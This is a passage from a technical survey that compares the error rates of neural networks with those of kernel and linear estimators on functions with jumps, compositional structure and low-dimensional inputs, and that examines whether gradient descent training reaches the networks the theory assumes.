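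Trend filtering applies the same idea to changes in slope, or to higher derivatives. When it penalises changes in slope, the fit consists of straight pieces and the data determine where they join, which makes it a locally adaptive spline. If the target's slope has bounded variation, trend filtering's rate is n^(−4/5). According to Sadhanala and colleagues, trend filtering is minimax optimal in one dimension, but as of 2016 nobody had studied its optimality in higher dimensions.

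These problems are convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and a computer can approximate it to any desired accuracy. The theorems about deep networks have to assume that training finds a global minimum.

### Networks with one hidden layer

Trend filtering is closely related to shallow networks, which have only one hidden layer. With one input, such a network computes

f(x) = Σ vₖ ReLU(wₖx − bₖ),

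plus possibly a straight line. Each unit adds a kink where the slope changes by |vₖwₖ|. Weight decay, a common penalty in training, adds a multiple of ½ Σ (vₖ² + wₖ²) to the training error. A slope change of 4 costs 8.5 with v = 4 and w = 1, but only 4 with v = w = 2. In general, the cheapest way to produce a kink costs exactly |vₖwₖ|. Weight decay is therefore a penalty on the total change in slope, much as in trend filtering.

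*Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, by Parhi and Nowak, studies the version with D inputs. It measures a target's roughness through its Radon transform, the set of its integrals over all flat surfaces of dimension D − 1. *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* (2023) reviews a result that explains why this measure suits networks. If we minimise a training loss plus a multiple of this roughness over all functions, not just networks, one of the solutions is a shallow ReLU network.

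Parhi and Nowak prove that shallow networks reach the minimax rate, up to logarithms, on targets of limited roughness in this sense. This rate avoids the curse of dimensionality, while linear methods suffer from it. The network exponent follows from Siegel and Xu's result that m trainable ReLU units approximate such targets with a squared error of about m^(−1−3/D). Noise adds an error of about m/n, and choosing m to balance the two gives a rate of n^(−(D+3)/(2D+3)). Linear methods can do no better than n^(−3/(D+3)), as in the calculation for single ReLU neurons. With one input, these rates are n^(−4/5) and n^(−3/4), the same as for trend filtering and the best linear method. With D = 10 and a million examples, the errors are about 0.0004 for networks and 0.04 for linear methods, ignoring constants and logarithms.

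The key factor here is that training can move the hidden units. Wu and Long compare shallow networks with random feature models, which have the same architecture but fix the hidden weights randomly and train only the output weights. Even a single neuron is hard for random feature models to approximate. With a non-smooth activation such as ReLU, this holds regardless of the size of the neuron's hidden weights.

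A single neuron is hard for a kernel method to fit because of how the method penalises functions. Wang (2026), in *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, writes a function as an average over all possible ReLU units, each multiplied by a coefficient g. Training all the weights corresponds to penalising the average size of g, while a kernel method penalises its root mean square. To imitate one neuron, we can set g to 10,000 on a fraction 0.0001 of very similar units and to zero elsewhere. The average size of g is then 1, but its root mean square is 100. Kernel methods therefore tend to spread the function over many units, which makes the fit smoother. Wang notes that kernel methods are also easier to optimise.

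### Targets that need depth

To fit a jump across a flat surface at an unknown angle, a network needs trainable units but not depth, since two ReLU units in a single hidden layer can approximate the jump. Thresholding can also find the angle. Candès studied an estimator that thresholds ridgelets, which are wavelets that, like neurons, vary in only one direction.

Curved edges are different because, in two dimensions, each unit in a single hidden layer varies in only one direction, while the edge of a disc has energy in every direction. At frequency length r, there are about r distinguishable directions, so m units leave most of the energy beyond r = m unexplained, a total of about 1/m. Adding the error from noise, m/n, gives a total error of at best about n^(−1/2), the same rate as for thresholded wavelets. This argument is rough and doesn't prove a limit for every way of training shallow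 networks.

A second hidden layer solves this problem for a disc. The first layer represents m straight edges, and the second picks out the points on the inner side of all of them, which form a polygon with m sides. A polygon with 100 sides and its corners on a circle of diameter 1 has an area about 0.0005 smaller than the disc's. The error shrinks like m^(−2), which restores the rate of n^(−2/3). To benefit from edges smoother than α = 2, the network has to represent curved boundaries, which takes more layers in a ReLU network.

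### What superiority over linear estimators establishes

The 2018 paper by Imaizumi and Fukumizu limits its claim to "the advantage of DNNs against linear estimators", though it also argues that curvelets and related methods cannot be optimal because they were designed for C² boundary curves (α = 2) and the paper allows more general boundaries. This objection is fair for boundaries smoother than C², but in two dimensions thresholded curvelets already match the network's rate at α = β = 2.

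The theorems support the claim that, given enough data, kernel methods with fixed settings do worse than the best-fitting network on piecewise smooth targets. They don't show that depth is generally the reason. Many nonlinear methods have the same advantage over kernel methods for jumps in one dimension, and one layer of trainable units is enough for flat edges in any dimension. Depth matters when the boundary is curved, though other methods can still match deep networks in two dimensions.

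If a network beats kernel ridge regression because the target has jumps, other methods that adapt to jumps should achieve much of the same improvement, at least when D is small or the boundaries are rough. Regression trees are a convenient way to test this on real tabular data. If the network also beats the trees by a wide margin, jumps alone probably don't explain its advantage over kernel ridge regression, unless D is large and the boundaries are smooth.

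## Telling non-smoothness apart from composition and low-dimensional structure

A network can also beat a kernel method on a smooth target if the target has a simple structure that the kernel method cannot use. The functions g(w·x) on Hayakawa and Suzuki's list are the easiest example. They depend on the D inputs only through one weighted sum, whose weights w are unknown.

### A parabola in an unknown direction

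Suppose D = 100, the inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and the target is (w·x)², shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A parabola has derivatives of every order. Multiplying it out gives

(w·x)² = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ xᵢxⱼ,

which contains 5,050 different products xᵢxⱼ. But the 100 entries of w determine all the coefficients. A method that fits w directly by least squares therefore has an error of about 100σ²/n, or 0.01 with 10,000 examples and σ = 1.

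A linear estimator has to learn the coefficients separately. Let every direction w be equally likely. As with the randomly placed jump, the average error of a linear estimator depends only on the target's mean and covariance. Here the covariance spreads the variance evenly over all quadratic patterns on the sphere, of which there are 5,049. The average error is therefore at least

5,049/(5,049 + n/σ²),

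which is 0.34 with 10,000 examples. Bringing it down to 0.01 takes about 500,000 examples, 50 times as many as the direct fit needs.

For the usual kernels, this bound holds for every w, not just on average. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, is rotation-invariant, meaning that rotating all the inputs together leaves their similarities unchanged. Kernel ridge regression with such a kernel therefore has the same expected error whichever way w points. If we knew w, we could use a kernel that compares only w·x with w·x′, and the problem would become one-dimensional. A network has the advantage because it can learn w from the outputs.

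Misiakiewicz (2022), in slides for the talk *When do neural networks outperform kernel methods?*, explains the difference by the directions of the hidden units. If these are fixed at random, nearly all are almost perpendicular to w, with a squared correlation of about 1/D, but training can turn them towards w. To learn a single neuron, a network needs a number of examples proportional to D, whereas a rotation-invariant kernel with about D^ℓ examples learns only the target's best degree-ℓ polynomial approximation.

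### The error rate for one unknown direction

For the parabola, both errors fall like 1/n and differ only in their constants. If g can be any function of smoothness β, the exponents differ too. The network's rate is then n^(−2β/(2β+1)) up to logarithmic factors, the same as for a function of one variable.

To find the linear rate, consider the targets K^(−β) cos(K w·x), which satisfy the same smoothness bound for every K. As w varies, the cosine can have any of about K^D distinguishable frequencies. A linear estimator that keeps all of them takes on noise of about K^D/n, and one that drops them has an error of about K^(−2β). These are equal at K = n^(1/(2β+D)), so no linear estimator can beat

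n^(−2β/(2β+D)).

The best linear method achieves only the ordinary minimax rate for β-smooth functions of D variables, even when the target is known to depend on a single direction. With β = 2, D = 10 and a million examples, the error is 0.000016 for networks and 0.019 for the best linear method, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The gap closes if β is much larger than D. At β = 50 in the same example, the linear error is only about three times the network's. In 100 dimensions, a function can be smooth by ordinary standards and still not be smooth enough to close the gap.

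### Compositions

Schmidt-Hieber proves the network rate for a much larger class, in which the target is a chain of functions

f\* = g_q ∘ … ∘ g₁ ∘ g₀.

Each gᵢ can have several outputs. Each output depends on at most tᵢ variables and has smoothness βᵢ. The network with the lowest training error then has an error, up to a factor of (log n)³, equal to the largest of the terms

n^(−2βᵢ\*/(2βᵢ\*+tᵢ)), where βᵢ\* = βᵢ · min(βᵢ₊₁, 1) · … · min(β_q, 1).

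The worst stage determines the rate. The effective smoothness βᵢ\* accounts for later stages that amplify errors. If the last stage is a square root, with smoothness 1/2, then near zero an error of 0.0001 in its input can become an error of 0.01 in its output. This halves the effective smoothness of the earlier stages. A later stage with smoothness above 1 leaves their effective smoothness unchanged. Schmidt-Hieber also proves that no method has a better exponent, provided that no stage takes more variables than any earlier stage.

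For example, suppose a target combines 100 inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, with β = 2 throughout. Every tᵢ is 2, so the network's rate is n^(−2/3), or 0.0001 at a million examples. The composite function also has smoothness 2, but as a general function of 100 variables its rate would be n^(−1/26), or 0.59. Linear estimators cannot beat this slower rate, because the class of such targets includes functions of a single weighted sum of the inputs, since the tree can compute that sum in pairs.

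Schmidt-Hieber compares networks with wavelet estimators on targets of the form h(x₁ + … + x_D), where h has smoothness β of at most 1. With D = 10, β = 1 and a million examples, the network's rate of n^(−2/3) gives 0.0001, while the bound for wavelets, n^(−2β/(2β+D)), gives 0.1. These wavelets are products of one-variable wavelets, so they line up with the input axes, while the target varies along a diagonal. The bound holds even when the best coefficients to keep are known in advance, so thresholding can't improve the rate as it does for a jump on a line. But since h may have kinks, this result alone doesn't separate composition from non-smoothness, as the parabola and the cosines do.

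Methods other than neural networks can also exploit composition. *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions* (Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber, 2022) studies targets h(g₁(x₁) + … + g_D(x_D)) in which every function has smoothness 1. The minimax rate is n^(−2/3) up to logarithms. The paper proves that Gaussian process regression with any kernel can do no better than n^(−(D+2)/(2D+2)), which is slower than the minimax rate when D is 3 or more. Deep Gaussian processes, which feed the output of one random function into the next, reach the minimax rate. *Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors* (2021) defines the class of compositions for which this works. Its method assigns a probability to each possible composition structure, and then a Gaussian process to each function in that structure.

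As D grows, Giordano and colleagues' general bound slows only to n^(−1/2). For Gaussian processes built from wavelets, they prove a much slower limit, n^(−2/(D+2)), and they leave open whether every Gaussian process is this slow. The cosine calculation suggests that every one is, because with β = 1 those cosines belong to the class the paper studies, and the mean prediction of a Gaussian process is a linear estimator.

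### When the inputs share the target's structure

Kernels do well on some image datasets despite their difficulty with unknown directions. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to the covariance of the inputs. In the paper's model, the target depends only on the input's components in d₀ signal directions. The input has variance r² in each of these directions and variance 1 in each of the other D − d₀ directions, with r at least 1.

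A rotation-invariant kernel then behaves as if the number of inputs were

d_eff = max(d₀, D/r²).

They prove that with between about d_eff^ℓ and d_eff^(ℓ+1) examples, kernel ridge regression learns the best polynomial approximation of degree ℓ and essentially nothing more. The result holds in the limit of large D, and it applies to each target separately, not only to the worst one.

The simulations use D = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. If all directions have equal variance, d_eff is 1,024, and learning a quadratic takes about a million examples. If the signal directions have variance 64, d_eff drops to 16, and about 256 examples are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. The 16 signal directions then account for about half of the input's total variance, so they strongly affect the kernel's measure of similarity between inputs, and the kernel method can learn the quadratic without first identifying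 them.

The simulated targets were polynomials of degree 4, which are smooth. The kernel was a neural tangent kernel (NTK), the fixed kernel that describes a very wide network whose weights barely move in training. For fully connected networks, it is rotation-invariant at any depth. A trained network with 4,096 hidden units had a much lower test error than the kernel. The kernel's error rose quickly as the signal variance shrank, and the network's rose more slowly. Plotted against log n/log d_eff, the kernel's error curves for different signal variances nearly coincided, as the theorem predicts. Ghorbani and colleagues prove only that a good network exists at every signal variance, so their theory does not explain why the trained network's error rose.

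Ghorbani and colleagues also tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of clothing, each with 784 pixels. On the original images, a two-layer network, its kernel counterparts and even a quadratic polynomial had similar accuracy. They then added noise to the high-frequency part of every training and test image, which makes the variance more even across directions. The kernels' accuracy fell quickly, while the network's fell much less.

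In a second test, they replaced the low-frequency part of each image with random noise of the same mean and covariance, so only the weaker, high-frequency part carried information about the label. The kernels again deteriorated much faster than the networks, both on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The CIFAR-10 test compared a convolutional network with its own NTK.

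The first test helps judge the non-smoothness explanation because adding noise to the images creates no new jumps in the target. If anything, it makes the target smoother, since the expected label for a noisy image averages over the clean images that could have produced it. The gap between networks and kernels still widened, so changing the inputs alone can produce much of it. Jumps may still have contributed to whatever gap existed before the noise was added.

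The gap also shrinks if the kernel has the right structure built in. Misiakiewicz compares kernels on polynomials that sum the same function over every patch of neighbouring inputs. For degree-3 polynomials with 1,000 inputs and patches of 10, a fully connected kernel needs about a billion examples. A kernel that compares patches needs about 100,000, and one that also averages over all positions needs about 100. On CIFAR-10, the slides list accuracies of about 90% for the best convolutional kernels and over 99% for convolutional networks. Good kernel design therefore closes much of the gap, but the best convolutional kernels still make about ten times as many errors as the networks.

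### Rapid oscillation without jumps

The examples so far need many inputs. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, look for a gap with a single input, an angle on a circle. There the squared norm that the NTK penalises is, up to a constant factor,

Σ k² |c_k|²,

where c_k is the target's Fourier coefficient at frequency k. This is essentially the average squared slope. Doubling the frequency of a wave therefore quadruples the penalty. The k² comes from a kink in the kernel itself, which as a function of the angle between two inputs has a corner at zero. Making the underlying network deeper changes the constant but not the power of k. In their numerical check, the kernel's strength at frequency k fell with a power between −1.98 and −1.99 for networks of 2, 3, 5 and 10 layers.

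Their example of a hard target is the sawtooth that Yarotsky's construction uses to square numbers. A network with L layers produces 2^(L−1) peaks, so twelve layers produce 2,048. Each further layer adds a fixed amount to the size of the network's weights but doubles the sawtooth's frequency, which quadruples the kernel's penalty.

Ganguli and Constantinescu make the comparison fair by measuring the kernel against the best possible method for all targets that a small deep network can compute. For networks with L layers of width w and total weight size R, they bound the minimax error between Lw²R²/n and L²w²R²/n, up to logarithms. For the sawtooth, w = 2 and R = 6L, so on the order of L⁴ examples are enough. They report that the NTK needs at least on the order of 4^L.

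This figure is probably too high, because it comes from a worst-case bound over all functions whose kernel norm is no larger than the sawtooth's, not from an analysis of the sawtooth itself. At L = 12, 4^L is about 17 million, or 8,000 examples per tooth. A moving average can fit the sawtooth well with only 200,000 examples, or about 100 per tooth. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1, averaging over a tenth of a tooth gives a squared error of about 0.001, compared with 0.083 for always predicting the mean. Kernel ridge regression with the NTK also averages over nearby points here and should do about as well. The number of examples it needs would then grow in proportion to the number of teeth, as 2^L.

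That is still exponential in L, so the qualitative conclusion holds, but the gap appears at a greater depth. If we keep the factors from w and R, the bound for the best method is 144L⁴. With the other constants set to 1, 4^L overtakes this bound at 11 layers, while 2^L overtakes it only at 26.

The sawtooth is continuous but has kinks. It is hard for the kernel because it oscillates rapidly, not because of the kinks. A single cosine with the same number of peaks accounts for 98.6% of its variance, so replacing the sawtooth with that cosine would remove every kink and leave the kernel with almost the same problem. For any fixed L, the kernel can learn all the teeth with enough data, so this disadvantage is in the constants that error rates leave out.

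This disadvantage disappears on slowly varying targets, and with plenty of data the NTK can be more accurate than a network. Ganguli and Constantinescu fitted cos(kπz), for k from 1 to 5, to noiseless data. At k = 1 with 50 examples, the network's error was 2.5 × 10^(−6) and the NTK's was 3.4 × 10^(−5). With 5,000 examples, the NTK's errors were about 10^(−11) and the network's about 10^(−7). The network had two layers and 2,048 hidden units, and its finite width probably limited its accuracy.

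Gradient descent failed to fit sawtooths of five or more layers, so the direct demonstration of the gap used sparse parity instead. Each of D inputs is 1 or −1, and the target is the product of k of them, for instance x₁x₂x₃x₄. The method isn't given the positions of these k inputs. This target is a polynomial, so it is smooth as a function of real-valued inputs.

| Inputs D | Factors k | Examples n | NTK error | Network error |
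|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.07 | 0.00028 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

Always predicting 0 gives an error of 1, so for k = 4 the NTK learned nothing. The network had one hidden layer of 512 units, and ordinary training found these solutions. The NTK's penalty constant was fixed instead of tuned, but tuning could not have closed the gap. There are 27,405 ways to choose four inputs out of 30, and the resulting products are uncorrelated. A linear estimator given n noiseless outputs can reproduce at most n independent patterns. With 10,000 examples, its error averaged over all the products is therefore at least 1 − 10,000/27,405, or 0.64, even with a kernel designed for products of four inputs.

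Ganguli and Constantinescu estimate the NTK's requirement at about D^k, which is 810,000 for the third row. The count of 27,405 products suggests that a well-tuned kernel would start making progress much sooner, but it would still be far behind the network.

### Inputs that fill few dimensions

Another kind of structure lies in the inputs alone. Photographs, for example, may effectively fill far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Nakada and Imaizumi, 2019) measures this effective dimension with the Minkowski dimension d. If covering the inputs with boxes of side ε takes about ε^(−d) boxes, the dimension is d. A smooth surface in 100-dimensional space has d = 2, and fractals can have fractional values.

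Networks provably reach a rate of n^(−2β/(2β+d)) on β-smooth targets, up to logarithmic factors. The proof is similar to Yarotsky's, except that the network needs polynomials only in the small cubes that contain data.

Estimates of d for real images vary a lot. For MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, three standard estimators gave 13, 29 and 37. For CIFAR-10 they gave 9, 26 and 28. With β = 2 and a million examples, the predicted error is 0.04 if d is 13, 0.26 if d is 37, and 0.93 if d is the full 784. Low-dimensional inputs may therefore explain why learning from images is possible at all, but the predicted error depends heavily on which estimate of d is right.

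Low intrinsic dimension does not clearly favour networks over kernels. Nakada and Imaizumi argue that it does, because earlier theorems for kernel and nearest-neighbour methods required the data to lie on a smooth surface or meet a similar condition, while theirs also covers fractals. But Hamm and Steinwart (2020), in *Adaptive Learning Rates for Support Vector Machines*, prove the same rate for ordinary kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel, using the same notion of dimension, which they call box-counting dimension. Their method doesn't require knowing d or β. It splits the data in half, fits several kernel widths and penalties on one half, and picks the pair that predicts best on the other.

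Later work on kernels supports the same conclusion. Hamm and Steinwart (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension Adaptive Partitioning for Kernel Methods*, achieve minimax rates that depend on the intrinsic dimension by fitting separate kernel models to different parts of the input space. In their experiments, these methods learned just as well when the data was embedded in a much higher-dimensional space. Takhanov (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning*, finds that on some fractals the dimension that matters for kernels such as the Laplace kernel is well below the Minkowski dimension.

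Nakada and Imaizumi also report simulations in which networks beat nearest-neighbour and moving-average methods on inputs with D = 5 and d = 2 or 4. They attribute the result to the shape of the input set, which is not a smooth surface. But their target is a sum of one-variable functions, each with a kink at 0.5. Composition, non-smoothness and intrinsic dimension could all have contributed, and the simulations do not vary them separately.

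Networks may regain an advantage when the low dimension appears only at a later stage of a composition. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (Nagler and Langer, 2026) combines the two assumptions by letting each function in the composition have its own smoothness s and act on a set with its own dimension d. The rate is n^(−2s/(2s+d)) up to logarithms, where s and d come from the stage with the largest ratio d/s. The theorem covers fully connected networks but, like the earlier theorems, assumes that training finds the exact minimum.

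Suppose 100 inputs fill all 100 dimensions, the first stage compresses them into three weighted sums, and the second stage is a function of those sums with s = 2. Weighted sums are infinitely differentiable, so the second stage determines the rate, which is n^(−4/7), or 0.0004 at a million examples. A Gaussian kernel adapts to the dimension of the inputs, which is 100 here, so its rate is n^(−1/26), or 0.59 with the same number of examples.

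### Which method theory favours

We can separate the effect of a jump from the effect of an unknown direction by changing one at a time. The table gives exponents, so 1/2 means a rate of n^(−1/2), and a larger exponent means a faster rate.

| Target | Network, any D | Best linear method, D = 1 | Best linear method, D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump: step(w·x − b) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| No jump: g(w·x) with β = 2 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1/26 |

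With one input, there is no direction to find, and the jump causes the whole gap between linear methods and networks. With 100 inputs, linear methods are far behind in both rows, and removing the jump hardly helps them. So in high dimensions, most of a network's advantage on a target with a flat edge comes from finding the edge's direction.

Piecewise smooth functions generally combine non-smoothness with composition. The boundary function step(x_D − h(x′)) is itself a composition, which is why Imaizumi and Fukumizu's network can represent it efficiently. Except in one dimension, their theorem is therefore as much about composition as about jumps.

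The cases share the problem described by the convex-hull theorem, which is that a linear estimator must also learn averages of the targets. These averages form a much larger class, as they do for steps. Averages of waves in different directions include general functions of D variables, and averages of four-input products include polynomials with thousands of separate coefficients. The original targets don't have to be rough for this to happen. The sawtooth fits less neatly. A class containing only one function has no larger hull, so the sawtooth belongs here as a member of the class of all functions that small deep networks can compute.

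Most of the results fall into groups according to whether the target function is smooth and whether it has an unknown direction or composition to exploit.

| | No such structure | Unknown direction or composition |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Networks and kernel methods tie, and kernel methods are easier to fit | Networks and deep Gaussian processes win, unless β is much larger than D |
| Jumps or uneven smoothness | Networks beat kernel methods, but so do thresholded wavelets and often trees | Networks win by the widest margin over kernel methods, though in two dimensions curvelets and bandlets can match them |

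Low-dimensional inputs do not need their own column because both networks and Gaussian kernels adapt to them. The word "unknown" is essential in the right-hand column because someone who knows the direction or the relevant patches can build them into a kernel, and a smooth target then belongs in the left-hand column.

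## Checking whether training finds the network the theory assumes

The fast rates for deep networks are proved for the empirical risk minimiser, which nobody knows how to compute efficiently in general. The advantage on targets with jumps therefore applies in practice only if gradient descent ends close enough to the minimum.

### How close is close enough

Schmidt-Hieber bounds the true error from both sides using Δ, the expected amount by which the training error exceeds the minimum. For any ε between 0 and 1,

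(1 − ε)²Δ − τ ≤ true error ≤ (1 + ε)²(A + Δ) + τ.

Here A is the squared approximation error and τ is the error from fitting noise. For a network with S non-zero weights, τ is about S/n, up to logarithmic factors and a constant.

Δ appears on both sides because a network with few non-zero weights can fit only a little of the noise, so its training error is roughly σ² plus its true error. If the training error is too high by Δ, so is the true error.

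For the photograph with α = β = 2 and a million examples, Δ has to be about 0.0001 or less. With σ = 1, the training error is about 1, and noise alone shifts it by about 0.0014 from one data set to the next. We therefore can't tell from the training error whether training came close enough to the minimum, because we don't know the minimum for our data set to within 0.0001.

Practical networks are also much larger than the sparse ones in the theorem. Schmidt-Hieber's example is AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images. Training can often reach the minimum in a network of that size by fitting the data exactly, including the noise. But many different networks then have zero training error, and the bound is useless because S/n is above 1. The error on new data depends on which of these networks training finds.

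Imaizumi and Fukumizu acknowledge that the superiority they prove "does not depend on the property of learning algorithms" and comes only from what networks can express and how many degrees of freedom they need. They set training aside because they consider practical deep learning too complicated for a study of all its factors at once to be very meaningful.

Setting training aside is a sensible research strategy, since a network class that needs too many weights to approximate a target would do badly however we trained it. But this strategy leaves open whether trained networks have the advantage. In *Benefit of deep learning with non-convex noisy gradient descent*, Suzuki and Akiyama (2020) call such analyses, including Suzuki's own theorems, "not compatible with tractable optimization algorithms".

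### Why very wide networks can behave like kernel methods

The best-understood case of network training is the NTK regime, in which the network is very wide and its weights barely move. Take a network with one hidden layer of m units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aₖ σ(wₖ·x),

where σ is the activation function and the weights start at random values of about 1.

1. To change the output by 1, training can shift every hidden weight by about 1/√m. Each unit then contributes a change of about 1/m, and the m changes add up to 1.
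2. With m = 10,000, each weight moves by only about 0.01. Over such a short distance the output is nearly linear in the weights W: f_W(x) ≈ f_W₀(x) + ∇f_W₀(x)·(W − W₀), where W₀ are the starting weights. The error of this approximation is about 1/√m, or 0.01 again.
3. The gradient ∇f_W₀(x) depends on x and the random start but not on the training outputs. Training therefore amounts to linear regression on a fixed list of features. The corresponding kernel is K(x, x′) = ∇f_W₀(x)·∇f_W₀(x′), which settles down to the neural tangent kernel as the width grows.
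4. Each step of gradient descent with step size η replaces the current prediction g(x) by g(x) − (η/n) Σ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ) K(x, xᵢ). If g was linear in the training outputs before the step, it still is afterwards.

A network that starts as the zero function and trains in this regime for a fixed number of steps is therefore a linear estimator. If it starts as some other function, it is an affine estimator, which the convex-hull theorem also covers. Depth and architecture affect the estimator only through K.

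The lower bounds for linear estimators therefore apply to such a network, regardless of what it could represent with other weights. Its error rate on targets with jumps is no better than n^(−1/(D+1)). Averaging over random initializations doesn't help, because the bound holds for each one. Choosing the number of training steps on held-out data makes the method slightly nonlinear, but this is much like choosing a bandwidth and should help just as little.

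So a proof that trained networks beat kernel methods on functions with jumps has to assume training outside the NTK regime, with feature learning, where training changes the network's internal representation and no fixed kernel describes it. Ganguli and Constantinescu call the NTK regime "empirically the wrong model of how useful networks learn", because ordinary trained networks consistently outperform their own NTK on tasks with compositional structure.

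### A 2026 theorem about gradient descent

The NTK regime does allow proofs about real training algorithms. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, study a single fully connected network with smooth activations and inputs on a sphere. They prove that after T steps of gradient descent, the mean squared difference between the network and the corresponding kernel method is at most about

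C^L · D(ηT)⁴/m,

where L is the number of layers, m is the width of each layer and C is a constant. The factor 1/m is the square of the approximation error in step 2 above.

If the network is wide enough, this difference is negligible and the network has the same error rate as the kernel method, n^(−2r/(2r+γ)), which is minimax under the paper's conditions. Here r (which Zhou and colleagues call β) measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel, and γ measures how rich the kernel's function space is. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, reaches the same rate.

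The required width is polynomial in the number of training examples n, but enormous. With r = γ = 1/2, the rate is n^(−2/3) and the width must grow as n^(10/3), which is 10 billion units per layer for a thousand examples, ignoring constants. Stochastic gradient descent needs a width of order n⁴, or a trillion units per layer. In the paper's experiment, which used a quadratic polynomial as the target, much narrower networks of width 64 to 512 already followed the kernel method, and their test error came closer to the kernel's as the width increased.

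This is good evidence that neural networks and kernel methods still tie on smooth targets after training. It can't show that networks are better, because the proof works by showing that the trained network is almost a kernel method. Zhou and colleagues describe the performance as "comparable" to that of kernel methods and leave feature learning as an open problem.

The optimal rate also doesn't cover targets with jumps. It requires 2r + γ > 1, but by a rough calculation, 2r + γ is below 1 for such targets with the smooth activations in the theorem, if γ describes the kernel exactly. When the kernel's eigenvalues decay as a power law, extrapolating the formula to these targets gives a rate of n^(−1/(D+1)) on a D-dimensional sphere, which is again the limit for linear methods.

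### Low frequencies first

Gradient descent tends to fit the slowly varying part of a target before the rapidly varying part. Rahaman and colleagues named this tendency spectral bias in a 2019 paper. Davis and colleagues call it one important source of the gap between what networks can express and what trained networks achieve, especially for targets with jumps.

In the NTK regime, spectral bias follows from the update rule. Each eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern with an eigenvalue λ, and every training step multiplies the remaining error in that pattern by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. For ReLU networks with inputs on a circle, the patterns are waves, and the k² penalty that Ganguli and Constantinescu describe means the eigenvalue at frequency k is proportional to 1/k². A wave with 100 cycles therefore takes 10,000 times as many steps to learn as a wave with one.

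A jump contains all frequencies, and those above K contribute about 1/K to its mean squared size. After T steps, training has fitted the frequencies up to about √T, so the mean squared error from the unfitted ones falls like T^(−1/2). Cutting this error tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps. Longer training also fits more noise, which adds an error of about √T/n. The two errors are equal when T is about n, and the total is then about n^(−1/2), the rate for linear methods on a function with one jump.

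### How long it takes to grow a steep step

Outside the NTK regime, the hidden weights can grow and the network can sharpen a step instead of adding waves. We can calculate how long this takes in a simple case. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the target jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and we have unlimited, noiseless data. We fit the curve 1/(1 + exp(−ax)), which already has its step in the right place, so training only has to increase the steepness a.

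At steepness a, the mean squared error is about 0.19/a. The size of its slope with respect to a is about 0.19/a², so training increases a more and more slowly. With a step size of 1, reaching steepness a takes about 1.7a³ steps.

Depth changes this dramatically. If a is the product of several weights in successive layers, increasing one of them has a larger effect when the others are already large. The number of steps is then much smaller:

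| Target error | Final steepness a | Steps with one weight | Steps with two weights | Steps with ten weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19 | 12,000 | 480 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 190 | 12 million | 48,000 | 240 |
| 0.0001 | 1,900 | 12 billion | 4.8 million | 3,800 |

With ten layers, each weight only has to grow to about 2.1 to produce a steep step. This partly answers the concern that steep steps need large weights while trained weights stay small. Schmidt-Hieber attributes the small weights to the usual random starting values, which are at most about 1 and typically don't change much during training. Optimisers that rescale small gradients, such as Adam, should also help the weights grow faster.

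The calculation leaves out the harder part of the problem, finding the boundary. In two or more dimensions, the network has to arrange many units along an unknown curve or surface, and the training error can have many local minima. Schmidt-Hieber mentions a heuristic argument from the physics of disordered magnets that most local minima are nearly as good as the global one. A rigorous version would bound Δ for every method that ends in a local minimum, but he treats this only as a possible proof strategy.

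### A target that gradient descent cannot find

The sawtooth function, whose number of teeth doubles with each layer, is a clear case where a good network exists but gradient descent doesn't find it. Ganguli and Constantinescu treat this failure as an optimisation obstacle, separate from their statistical results.

A rough estimate suggests why the sawtooth is so hard to learn. At the start of training, the network's output varies slowly, and so does its derivative with respect to each weight, apart from a few kinks or jumps. The overlap between such a derivative and a wave with k cycles is at most about 1/k. For a sawtooth with 12 layers and 2,048 teeth, the useful signal in the gradient is therefore at most about 1/2,000. A gradient computed from n examples has a random error of about 1/√n, which is larger than this signal unless n is above about four million. Each further layer quadruples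 the number of examples needed.

The number of examples the best possible method needs grows only polynomially with depth, so here we can infer almost nothing about the trained network from the theorem about the minimiser.

For piecewise smooth targets, training doesn't have to find the exact network in the proof. The error bound requires only that it find a network in the class with nearly the lowest training error. Gradient descent probably won't find Yarotsky's construction, which uses sawtooth functions to square numbers, but the square function is smooth and training can approximate it in other ways.

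### Noisy gradient descent

Suzuki and Akiyama analyse an actual algorithm outside the NTK regime. They add random noise to every step of gradient descent, so the weights can escape from poor local minima:

new W = W − η · (gradient of training error plus penalty) + √(2η/ν) · (Gaussian noise).

The penalty is a weighted sum of squared weights, and the constant ν controls the amount of noise. The exact algorithm treats the penalty slightly differently to keep the steps stable. After enough steps, the weights behave like a random draw from a Bayesian posterior distribution, which gives more probability to weights with a low training error. Suzuki and Akiyama can then bound the prediction error without assuming that training finds the minimum.

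The theorem's target functions are sums of infinitely many sigmoid units in one hidden layer. Later units are steeper but much smaller in height, and the method is given these scales in advance. The targets have no jumps or kinks, since every unit has bounded derivatives up to third order. The theorem is therefore about learning unknown directions, like the earlier results on smooth functions g(w·x). It supports composition more than non-smoothness as the explanation for the networks' advantage over kernel methods.

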